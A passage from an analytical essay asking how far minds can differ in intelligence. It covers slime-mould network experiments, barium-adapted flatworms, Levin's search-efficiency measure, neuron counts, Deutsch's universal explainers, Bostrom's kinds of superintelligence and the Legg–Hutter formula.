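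Some achievements do have a maximum. Nobody can score more than 1 in matching pennies, and Wolfram himself calls his ten-state machine "a kind of (2-state) 'universal winner'". Counting a long run as an achievement is also odd, since the five-state champion does nothing useful with its 47 million steps.

A theorem about winning comes closer to what Wolfram needs. In *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments*, Klimenko and Klimenko (2020) consider learning programs that read each other's code before choosing a strategy in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has another that beats it. No program can defeat every rival in these games, because a rival could run that program on the rival's own code, see which strategy it would choose, and pick one that beats it.

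The proof assumes the rival has the champion's code and enough computing power to run it. Klimenko and Klimenko say a program may still become undefeatable if it has more information or resources than the others. That exception would cover a superintelligence that kept its code secret or had most of the world's computers.

Even where no program can beat all the others, the best ones may be far ahead of humans. Klimenko and Klimenko found a circle in the 2021 computer chess results, in which Stockfish beat Fat Fritz, Fat Fritz beat Houdini, and Houdini beat Stockfish. A human grandmaster would still have lost to all three.

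A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to be far better than people at what people care about, but it doesn't have to be better than every other possible program. Wolfram's argument shows at most that no system is best at everything, which doesn't rule out such a superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require a best possible machine either, and would stop if it reached one.

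Wolfram says a balance among many AIs may be the inevitable final outcome, but he concedes that "it might not be what happens in the shorter term". He also sees some danger in the current tendency to centralise AI systems.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) includes the program for a small simulation in which simple learners try to predict each other's moves, and the winners gain memory. Under some settings, one learner gets all the memory and keeps it. Frequent random moves let the loser recover, and if the total memory grows fast enough, no learner can take all of it.

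## Slime moulds and flatworms: problem solving without a brain

Wolfram finds intelligence in storms and cellular automata because he thinks they compute at the same level as brains. Some biologists find it in organisms and tissues that reach a goal without a brain, and that often find another way when something blocks the usual one. The weather would not count by this standard, because it has no evident goal. Goal-directed behaviour without a brain seems to be fairly common. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review, describes decision-like behaviour in single-celled paramecia, slime moulds and pea plants.

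### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cell can form a sheet of up to several square metres. Fluid streams through it in a network of tubes that keeps changing shape as the cell crawls in search of food.

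In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues showed that the slime mould can find the shortest way through a maze. They let it fill the maze and put food at two points. The parts in dead ends then shrank, and only the shortest of the remaining routes survived, as a single tube between the two pieces of food (*Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism*, 2001).

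A maze is an easier problem for a slime mould than for a rat. The rat has to try one corridor at a time and remember where it has been, while the slime mould starts out in every corridor and only has to withdraw from the wrong ones. On the day the maze result appeared, NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that experts on slime moulds considered it "far from remarkable".

Later experiments used harder tasks. In *Minimum-Risk Path Finding by an Adaptive Amoebal Network*, Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) lit the surface unevenly. *Physarum* avoids bright light, so its tubes followed the pattern of light and shade instead of taking the shortest path between the food sources.

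Tero and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, had a slime mould connect the cities around Tokyo, a problem that railway engineers had also faced. They put 36 pieces of food at the cities' positions in an arena about 17 centimetres wide and placed a small slime mould at Tokyo. Within about a day it had spread over most of the available land and then thinned out into a network of tubes connecting the food. In some runs, bright light kept it away from areas representing mountains, lakes and the sea.

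Tero and colleagues compared these networks with the real railway, measuring both against the shortest possible network that connects all the cities. The railway is about 1.8 times as long as that minimum network, and the slime mould's networks averaged 1.75 times as long. In both the railway and the slime mould's networks, the average distance between two cities was 0.85 times that in the minimum network. A single break would cut off part of the railway in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for the slime mould networks guided by light and 20 per cent for the others.

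No part of the slime mould has a map of the cities. Tero and colleagues imitated the whole process with a simulation in which tubes widen when a lot of fluid flows through them and narrow when little does:

d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*|^γ / (1 + |*Q*|^γ) − *D*

*D* is how easily fluid passes through a tube, *Q* is the flow, and γ controls how sharply the tube responds to the flow. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same two junctions, and one is twice as long. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the shorter tube carries twice the flow. It becomes wider than the longer one, which gives it an even larger share of the flow, and the longer tube may wither. A tube that leads to a dead end has no through-flow, so it withers too. The same rule would therefore explain how the slime mould solved the maze.

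With suitable settings, the simulation did better than both the slime mould and the railway. Its ratio of fault tolerance to length was 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for the other two, and its average distance between cities was almost the same.

### Flatworms that regrow their heads

Planarians, a type of flatworm, do have a brain, with several thousand neurons according to *Neurophysiological measurements of planarian brain activity*. They belong here because they can regrow their whole head, including the brain, after losing it.

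In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept planarians in a dilute solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium into and out of cells, and nerve cells depend on that flow. Within 72 hours, about 83 per cent of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared at the wound after about 15 days. By day 37 the worms, still in the solution, had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water they had lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within a day.

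The adapted heads differed from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 gene transcripts (the working copies cells make of their genes), or 2 per cent of the total. Planarians are unlikely to have met barium at this strength as they evolved, so they probably have no specific defence against it. It is therefore unclear how their cells came to adjust the right genes.

That experiment pooled tissue from many worms, so it could not show whether each worm had found its own solution. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) sequenced twelve adapted worms individually and compared them with untreated worms. Only 132 of almost 40,000 genes differed in activity. Ten of the twelve adapted worms had much the same pattern of gene activity, and the other two shared a different one. Kapsetaki and colleagues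 call the second pattern only suggestive because it rests on two animals. Worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of thirty differed consistently in only two transcripts.

These results fit two explanations. The worms' cells may be good at searching for a solution, and there may be only one or two to find. Or the worms may have a general stress response that happens to work against barium. The worms were clones, so they would share any such response and end up alike without searching. Sequencing destroys the worm, so nobody has been able to follow one animal as it adapts to see whether its cells try different combinations of genes.

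### The size of a goal

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who took part in both barium studies, thinks the tissue is solving a problem in much the same sense as an animal that finds its way around an obstacle. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) starts from the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". The search for those means can take place outside ordinary space. Cells can move through a space of possible gene activities, and a growing tissue through a space of possible body shapes.

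Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the scale of the goals they can reliably reach despite outside interference and disturbances to their own parts. An amoeba can crawl to food a few cell lengths away, while flatworm tissue can restore the anatomy of a whole animal over several weeks. Levin holds that living bodies contain such agents at every level, from molecular networks to whole organisms, and that small agents can combine into larger ones with larger goals.

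Chis-Ciure and Levin cite experiments that give some literal meaning to calling the finished head a "goal". Cells have voltages across their membranes, and in a flatworm these form a pattern along the body. Researchers changed the pattern with a drug that lets ions through the membranes. The worms still looked normal and had one head, but when the researchers cut them up, the middle pieces grew a head at both ends, and they did so again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern therefore determines what the tissue will build after an injury, and that may differ from the worm's present shape.

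Chis-Ciure and Levin also estimate that an amoeba can look about 0.3 seconds ahead and flatworm tissue six hours. The first figure is the time a chemical signal takes to diffuse across the cell, and the second is the length of one phase in a stem cell's life. They describe such estimates as educated guesses, and neither figure is evidence that the amoeba or the tissue actually looks ahead.

### Counting how much search an agent saves

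To compare such different agents, Chis-Ciure and Levin propose to measure intelligence as search efficiency. They describe a problem by five things:

- the states the system can be in, including the starting states and the goal
- the moves that lead from one state to another, each with a cost
- the constraints, which rule out impossible moves
- a way of evaluating states
- the number of steps the agent can look ahead

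The search efficiency is then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost of reaching the goal for the agent, and τ_blind is the average cost for a blind searcher that chooses among the permitted moves at random. The cost can be time, energy or a number of steps. A K of 0 means that the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it is ten times as efficient.

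Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. A cell wandering at random takes roughly *L*²/*D* to get a distance *L* from its starting point, where *D* measures how quickly such cells spread out. In experiments, *D* was between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute.

1. With *D* = 40, the blind search takes 10,000/40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds.
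2. With *D* = 30, it takes about 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds.
3. A cell that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds.
4. The ratio is therefore between 150 and 200, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

The time of 100 seconds may be too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin say elsewhere in the paper that the cell puts out a projection of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If the cell advances one projection at a time, it needs about 500 seconds, which lowers K to about 1.5, still well above chance.

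For the flatworm, they suppose that tolerating barium requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 transcripts. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or about 10²⁰ years. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

An earlier proposal, *Efficiency Theory* (2011), also compared the resources an algorithm uses with those that brute force would need. It matched intelligence with efficiency and computation with brute force, whereas the second step of Wolfram's argument treats intelligence as computational sophistication. A universal computer that searches at random is as sophisticated as any machine can be, but its K is 0. Measured by K, many systems can be intelligent and still differ by orders of magnitude, so the fact that intelligence is widespread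 is no reason to think that these systems are roughly equal in it.

### How the result depends on the problem

Chis-Ciure and Levin stress that K has meaning only relative to a defined problem, and the amoeba and the flatworm were solving different ones. The scores of 2 and 21 therefore do not show that a flatworm is 10¹⁹ times as intelligent as an amoeba. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages over all environments, K does not measure how an agent would do in other environments.

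The flatworm's score also depends heavily on assumptions about the blind searcher. Changing only the number of genes in the calculation has the following effect:

| Genes that must change | Genes to choose from | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138,026 | 38 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21 |
| 10 | 132 | 8 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |

The first row uses every known coding sequence in the worm, and the third uses the 132 genes from the 2026 experiment, which counted genes by a different method. Nobody knows how many genes have to change. If two are enough, the worms did hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations would work, K falls by another six points.

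Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline very conservative, and it is in one respect, because the blind searcher chooses only among the genes that turned out to matter, which the worm presumably couldn't have known in advance. But the assumption of ten genes is a guess, and it accounts for most of the score. They acknowledge the general difficulty, noting that a random search in a small brain circuit might run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, each giving a different K. They reply that using the measure requires researchers to state such choices openly, so that others can dispute them. This is a fair point in favour of the method, but it doesn't make the flatworm's 21 any more reliable.

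Comparisons within one problem are much safer. If one amoeba reaches the food in 100 seconds and another takes 1,000, their scores differ by exactly 1, whatever the blind searcher's time, because that time cancels out. These differences matter for superintelligence because people want to know how much better than a human another agent could be at the same task. K has a ceiling in every problem, which depends on the shortest possible time to reach the goal. A cell that already crawls straight to its food can improve only by crawling faster.

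### Whether the word fits

Critics of this research object to calling any of this behaviour intelligence or cognition, the broader term used in most of the dispute. Chis-Ciure and Levin report three objections. The philosopher Fred Adams holds that words such as "memory" and "decision" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells. He argues that real cognition requires representations, which must be about something, present it under one aspect rather than another, and be capable of being wrong. The philosopher Carrie Figdor criticises a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions" that ignores how each lineage evolved its abilities. Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found that some results did not replicate well.

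Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with the example of the two-headed flatworms. They argue that the voltage pattern represents a body that does not exist yet, and that it can be wrong, as when it leads to an abnormal shape. They reply to Figdor that calling a system intelligent is a claim about which methods help to predict and control it, and that experiments decide whether the claim is useful. This makes intelligence partly a matter of the observer's purposes, which may not satisfy someone who wants to know what the tissue is really doing. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree with Loy and colleagues that the experiments are difficult, but remain optimistic.

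Recent evidence on learning is mixed. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, tested whether a single cell can anticipate a regular event. Blue light slows the streaming of fluid inside an amoeba. They exposed 21 amoebae, one at a time, to four flashes of blue light separated by fixed periods of darkness, then left out the fifth flash. When it was due, the median streaming speed still fell by about 30 per cent, from 23.3 to 16.2 micrometres per second, and then recovered. The speed did not change significantly when the sixth and seventh flashes would have been due.

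Mueller and colleagues report that 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20 per cent. That figure exaggerates the effect, because it compares a cell's slowest three seconds or so in one interval with its typical speed in the interval before. Before any flashes, 5 cells met the same criterion in one stretch of the recording and 8 did in another. The fall in median speed is better evidence, but the people who measured it knew when each flash was due.

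Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, found no evidence that flatworms, which have brains, learned to associate light with an electric shock. They tried both older and newer procedures and used software to score the movements, to avoid subjective judgement. This doesn't affect the barium experiments, which involved no training, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about learning in much simpler organisms.

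Another objection is that simple physics explains the behaviour. For the slime mould it largely does, as the rule about tubes and flow shows. Nakagaki and Yamada mention in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold* that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture in which waves travel outwards, may also be able to solve a maze. Habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus, also needs little machinery. Nishi and colleagues model it mathematically in *Physarum*, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents designs for minimal genetic circuits that produce it.

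Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that any problem solver looks like "just physics" if one examines its parts closely enough. They are right that having a mechanism doesn't disqualify a system from being a problem solver. Neurons have mechanisms too, and a chess engine made only of instructions beats every human. Levin and Dennett (2020) make the related point in *Cognition all the way down* that biologists readily explain what the parts of a cell do for it but deny that this commits them to talk of purposes.

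Still, the search-efficiency formula does not distinguish an agent from an ordinary physical process. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl much sooner than it would by moving at random, so if the bottom is its "goal", its K is well above 0. Chis-Ciure and Levin would exclude the marble because their definition of intelligence also requires an agent to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles, and a small dent in the bowl would stop a marble. But that requirement is not part of the calculation, and the amoeba in their example met no obstacle either. To show that a system is intelligent in James's sense, researchers have to block its usual route and see whether it finds another, as the barium experiments did by blocking the worms' potassium channels.

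## Brains of different sizes: what more neurons add

A flatworm has several thousand neurons, a cat perhaps 100 million and a human about 100 billion. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram gives the last two figures and asks what a brain with 100 trillion might be able to do. The question is surprising coming from him, because his 2016 argument requires intelligence to be computational sophistication. If it is, and even a storm has as much of that as anything can have, extra neurons should make no difference.

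He writes at the outset that brains do a special kind of computation, which takes in a great deal of sensory data and reduces it to a few decisions about what to do next. If the subject were "computation in general", he writes, there wouldn't be much to talk about, because systems above a low threshold can generally reach the same maximum.

### More concepts and more shortcuts

Wolfram estimates that a human brain receives signals from a few million sensors, mostly in the eyes and skin. Its 100 billion neurons, with some 100 trillion connections between them, turn these signals into a few decisions a second. The brain can't simulate its surroundings in detail, so it relies on pockets of reducibility, the features of a complicated process that can be predicted with a shortcut. Wolfram's main claim is that a larger brain could keep more of these pockets in mind.

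He uses vocabulary as an example. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and a word such as "rock" groups countless different sights under one concept. Someone with a larger brain might manage millions of words and would need less grammar, since a single word could replace a whole phrase. Technical jargon already works this way and, like a larger vocabulary, takes longer to learn and makes it harder to say something slightly different.

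Other gains would come from working memory, which holds perhaps five to seven items in an adult human. With more of it, people could follow more deeply nested sentences and might control more complicated machines. Humans can fly helicopters, but they never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work. One person might also know enough separate fields to notice analogies that everybody now misses.

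Wolfram thinks that even a larger brain couldn't find shortcuts through computationally irreducible processes. It would probably take longer over each decision, because it would have more data to process. To follow several streams of thought at once, it would need a different architecture rather than more neurons of the usual kind.

At the end of the essay, he writes that human minds are pretty clearly not "at the top" of what is possible, though people like to think they are. He pictures every mind as occupying a region of the ruliad, his name for the entangled limit of all possible computations, with bigger brains occupying larger regions. A bigger brain could probably give us a simplified account of its thoughts, but we would miss the rest, much as a dog listening to a conversation about philosophy recognizes only an occasional word like "sit".

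This is very different from the Reddit answer. Wolfram still holds the Principle of Computational Equivalence, but he can no longer use it to compare minds, because he has stopped treating computational sophistication as what matters about them. He has in effect given up the second step of the argument, and without that step the principle has no bearing on how far other minds could surpass ours. He replaces it with mostly guesswork, as he makes fairly clear. His best evidence is that artificial neural networks have passed a series of thresholds in ability as they have grown.

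### Elephants and whales

Animals provide another, awkward test of whether larger brains are more intelligent. In *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, an episode of the podcast *Into the Impossible*, the host, Brian Keating, asks Wolfram why whales aren't building rockets. He says a sperm whale's brain is about six times as large as a human's, while Einstein's was reputedly a little smaller than normal.

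Neuron counts are more informative than brain weights because neurons are packed much more densely in some species' brains than in others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues obtain these counts by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the resulting liquid.

| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
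| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, yet elephants have no language like ours and almost no technology. Almost all the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Humans have nearly three times as many neurons as elephants in the cortex, which handles much of planning and language.

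Counting only cortical neurons may not explain differences in intelligence either. Other researchers, using a different counting method, have estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. Either the method overcounts, or pilot whales have abilities that nobody has thought to test, or the number of cortical neurons isn't decisive.

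Wolfram looks at brain size relative to the size of the animal, or "amount of brain for a given amount of sensory input". He says that the number of neurons grows roughly with an animal's surface area, because skin area determines how many touch sensors the animal has. Surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 71 times as much as a 70-kilogram person, so it should have about 71^(2/3), or 17, times as much skin. It has only three times as many neurons, so the person has nearly six times as many neurons per unit of skin.

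Correcting for body size puts humans back above elephants, but it can't fully account for intelligence, because by the same formula a person would become more intelligent by losing weight. The correction is also hard to apply to machines, because their builders can choose how many sensors to give them.

Among humans, brain size matters a little for intelligence. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the physicist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, which means that skull size is associated with about 9 per cent of the variation in scores (0.3 squared). Neanderthals had larger brains than we do, as Wolfram mentions. More neurons may well help when everything else stays the same, but almost everything else differs between species.

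### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks that brain size matters even less than this. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if Rees meant our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees meant that our brains lack something no extra hardware could supply, Deutsch argued, he was claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch equates with believing in the supernatural.

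The second half of that reply skips a step, because Rees could hold that the world can be explained, but not by us. Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that all minds that can explain anything at all can explain the same things.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, compares people with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think as broadly as they do. On hardware, he argues that human brains can think whatever an AGI can, because all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other. The only limits are speed and memory, and technology can equalise both. On software, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He would call an AGI a person because it would do this too.

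Deutsch's equality covers far fewer things than Wolfram's did in 2016, excluding storms and, in his view, cats. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain an extremely sophisticated program that copes with new surroundings without creating any explanation. A wolf chasing a rabbit can dodge trees it has never seen, but it can't tell a story about the chase.

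Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. An ape has much less memory, but people use only a small part of theirs at any one time. If he is right, most of the difference between a chimpanzee and a person comes from the program the brain runs, not from our extra neurons. Nobody can do the experiment, and Deutsch calls this a guess.

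Between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel's best objection was to ask whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so many people score this low that the cause must be software. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is easier to explain if brains differ. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some shared trait that researchers haven't identified. That is possible, but one could explain away almost any result this way.

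Deutsch has stronger evidence from prehistory. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, people capable of creating new knowledge invented almost nothing because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Later people, with no better brains, produced modern science. This is a good reason to doubt that neurons determine achievement, but it is weak evidence that a superintelligence would achieve little. If one group of universal explainers can stay in the Stone Age while another develops quantum theory, being a universal explainer puts no useful limit on how far an AGI could get ahead of us.

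### The argument from the Church–Turing thesis

Some people reach Deutsch's conclusion without relying on Popper. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admirer's essay, derives the idea of universal explainers directly from the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by rote.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, explains the reasoning in a reply to Toby Walsh, who had argued that there is nothing special about human intelligence. Under the thesis, a human is equivalent to a universal machine, which no computer can surpass. Yampolskiy adds that the human would need infinite resources to match the machine's endless tape.

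Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, extends the limit to anything physical. As far as physicists know, a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and quantum computers compute only functions that ordinary computers can also compute. Fox concludes that an intelligent machine could at most reduce the time and other resources needed to solve problems. But that is also the difference between Stockfish and a beginner working through its instructions by hand.

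A more basic weakness of the argument is that computing something is different from understanding it. The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that need no insight. Given an endless notebook and endless time, a person who knows no physics could simulate a physicist's brain neuron by neuron and still know no physics at the end. The universal computer here is the person together with the notebook, and somebody else wrote the program. Deutsch's claim about software is meant to fill this gap, but it is a claim about how knowledge grows, and no theorem about computers establishes it.

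Wolfram's essay also conflicts with the claim about hardware, at least for a brain without a notebook. He thinks what brains do is distinctly weaker than general computation, and that limited working memory is one reason people can't generally "run code" in their heads.

Yampolskiy later took the opposite side, claiming in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans are not general intelligences, so "human-level" and "general" should not be used as synonyms. He compares people who test for general intelligence to a drunkard who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, so they can't reveal what humans are unable to do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly says that we think we are general because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension.

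A defender of the Church–Turing argument can answer that a person could still do such a task by rote if it is computable, though perhaps not within a lifetime.

### Bostrom's three kinds

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into kinds by what makes them better than us. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, illustrates this with a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

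A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves if it gains members or organises them better. It is best at work that divides into parts. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast as an ordinary person will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching together will find it only a little sooner than one would alone. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

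The last kind, quality superintelligence, seems to conflict with the Church–Turing argument, and Bostrom concedes in a note that a human could carry out any computation by hand, very slowly. One member of the reading group therefore wondered whether quality was just speed. But running our own program a thousand times faster only adds speed. A mind has more quality if it runs a better program, even if a person with billions of years to spare could imitate that program on paper.

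Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something else. He thinks the three kinds of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. By that reasoning, humans have the same indirect reach, provided they can build a superintelligence of any kind. This is compatible with most of what Deutsch says, since people may eventually be able to do whatever a superintelligence can, given enough added hardware, and still be far outclassed until then.

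Bostrom compares humans with other animals to show that differences in quality matter. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, attributes our dominance on Earth to our brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. In the book, he points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, whose skills still far exceed those of any ape. This counts against the objection that people owe their power to living in large societies that pass on knowledge.

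Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, built from much the same parts. The comparison shows that a fairly modest biological change can have enormous consequences, but it doesn't show that another such change is available. If Deutsch is right, our ancestors crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't when they became universal explainers, and there is no second threshold for a machine to cross. Even so, people differ in how quickly and how well they explain things, and nobody has shown that the best of them are near a limit.

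Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that people draw the scale of intelligence around themselves, with a mouse at the bottom, a chimpanzee some way up, then a dull person, and Einstein at the far end. People who picture the scale this way tend to assume that it stops at about Einstein's level. But the dull person and Einstein have nearly identical brains, so they belong almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice, and nothing about the scale implies that it ends there.

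The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show how far the scale continues, and it depends on there being only one scale. An elephant has far more neurons than a human in one part of the brain and far fewer in another, so it is hard to say how far apart the two should be on a single scale.

### A mind a million times faster

Suppose Deutsch is right that other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory. Wolfram mentions in passing that digital electronics runs about a million times faster than the brain. Bostrom's estimate is higher, with components ten million times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a mind could do a thousand years of human thinking in about 8.77 hours.

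In that case, being "only faster" is hardly a limit. People with ordinary human brains developed both calculus and quantum theory within the last thousand years.

Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that an old computer chip too slow to recognise live speech could do it if it ran faster. He admits that this will remain speculation until someone can simulate a dog. Walsh may well be right about dogs, but we already know what human minds can do with a few more centuries, so his example is no reason to dismiss a much faster human mind.

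Deutsch calls the worry about faster hardware a fallacy, arguing that the same technology will speed up human thought. His argument assumes that people will benefit at about the same time as the machines. Programs are routinely moved to faster chips, but nobody knows how to move a brain to one. Until someone does, a person with a fast computer still has to read its output at the usual pace. Patel also doubted that human speed and memory would be easy to expand.

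The better objection is that thinking is only part of the work. To this mind, a day-long experiment would seem to last 2,700 years. Light takes 0.067 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres to the other side of the Earth, so even the fastest possible message would seem to take more than 18 hours. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope by being very small or living in a virtual world.

If a share *w* of a project consists of waiting for the world, and the rest is thinking that a mind does *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

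1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *s* at a million, a project that would take people ten years looks like this:

| Share of the ten years spent waiting | Time the fast mind needs |
|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes |
| 0.1 per cent | 4 days |
| 1 per cent | 5 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 1 year |
| 50 per cent | 5 years |

If 10 per cent of the time a task takes is spent waiting, a mind a million times faster finishes it only about ten times sooner, and making the mind faster still would gain almost nothing. A mathematical proof may need no waiting, but a trial of a drug that takes years to show its effects is almost all waiting.

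The share may also grow as a science matures. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes how quickly the easy experiments ran out. The first paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, involved making some graphene, putting it on a base and attaching a few wires. Later, a publishable experiment required laying one perfect sheet on another with a layer of boron nitride between them, placing wires at exact spots and then destroying the base, all without roughening any surface. Phil Goetz, another participant, estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised, which would hinder a single fast mind much less than difficult experiments would.

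This limit is serious but unrelated to computational equivalence. A fast mind could reduce the waiting by studying existing data more thoroughly, running many experiments at once and designing quicker instruments. With 2,700 years to plan tomorrow's experiment, it would presumably also waste fewer experiments.

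## The Legg–Hutter measure: one number for every possible agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula that gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1, whatever the agent is made of. Counting neurons, by contrast, is a poor way to compare a person with an elephant and useless for comparing either with a chess engine. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is a direct rival to the second step of Wolfram's argument because it scores an agent by its results, regardless of how sophisticated the computation behind them is.

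### The parts of the formula

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent's only goal is to collect reward. Almost any task can be described this way, just as a trainer can teach a dog many tricks with one kind of treat.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. With fair coins it should always guess 1, which is right half the time, while 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, a guess of 2 is right 64 per cent of the time and a guess of 1 only 32 per cent. A good agent would notice the bias after a while and switch to guessing 2.

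An agent's value in an environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

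The measure includes every such environment whose probabilities a Turing machine can calculate. Coin tosses qualify because only the odds have to be computable, not the outcomes. As far as physicists know, the universe also qualifies.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, *K*, by the length in bits of its shortest description, written as a program for some chosen universal machine, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

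Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 58 as wrong only because its rule is much more complicated.

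### From random actions to AIXI

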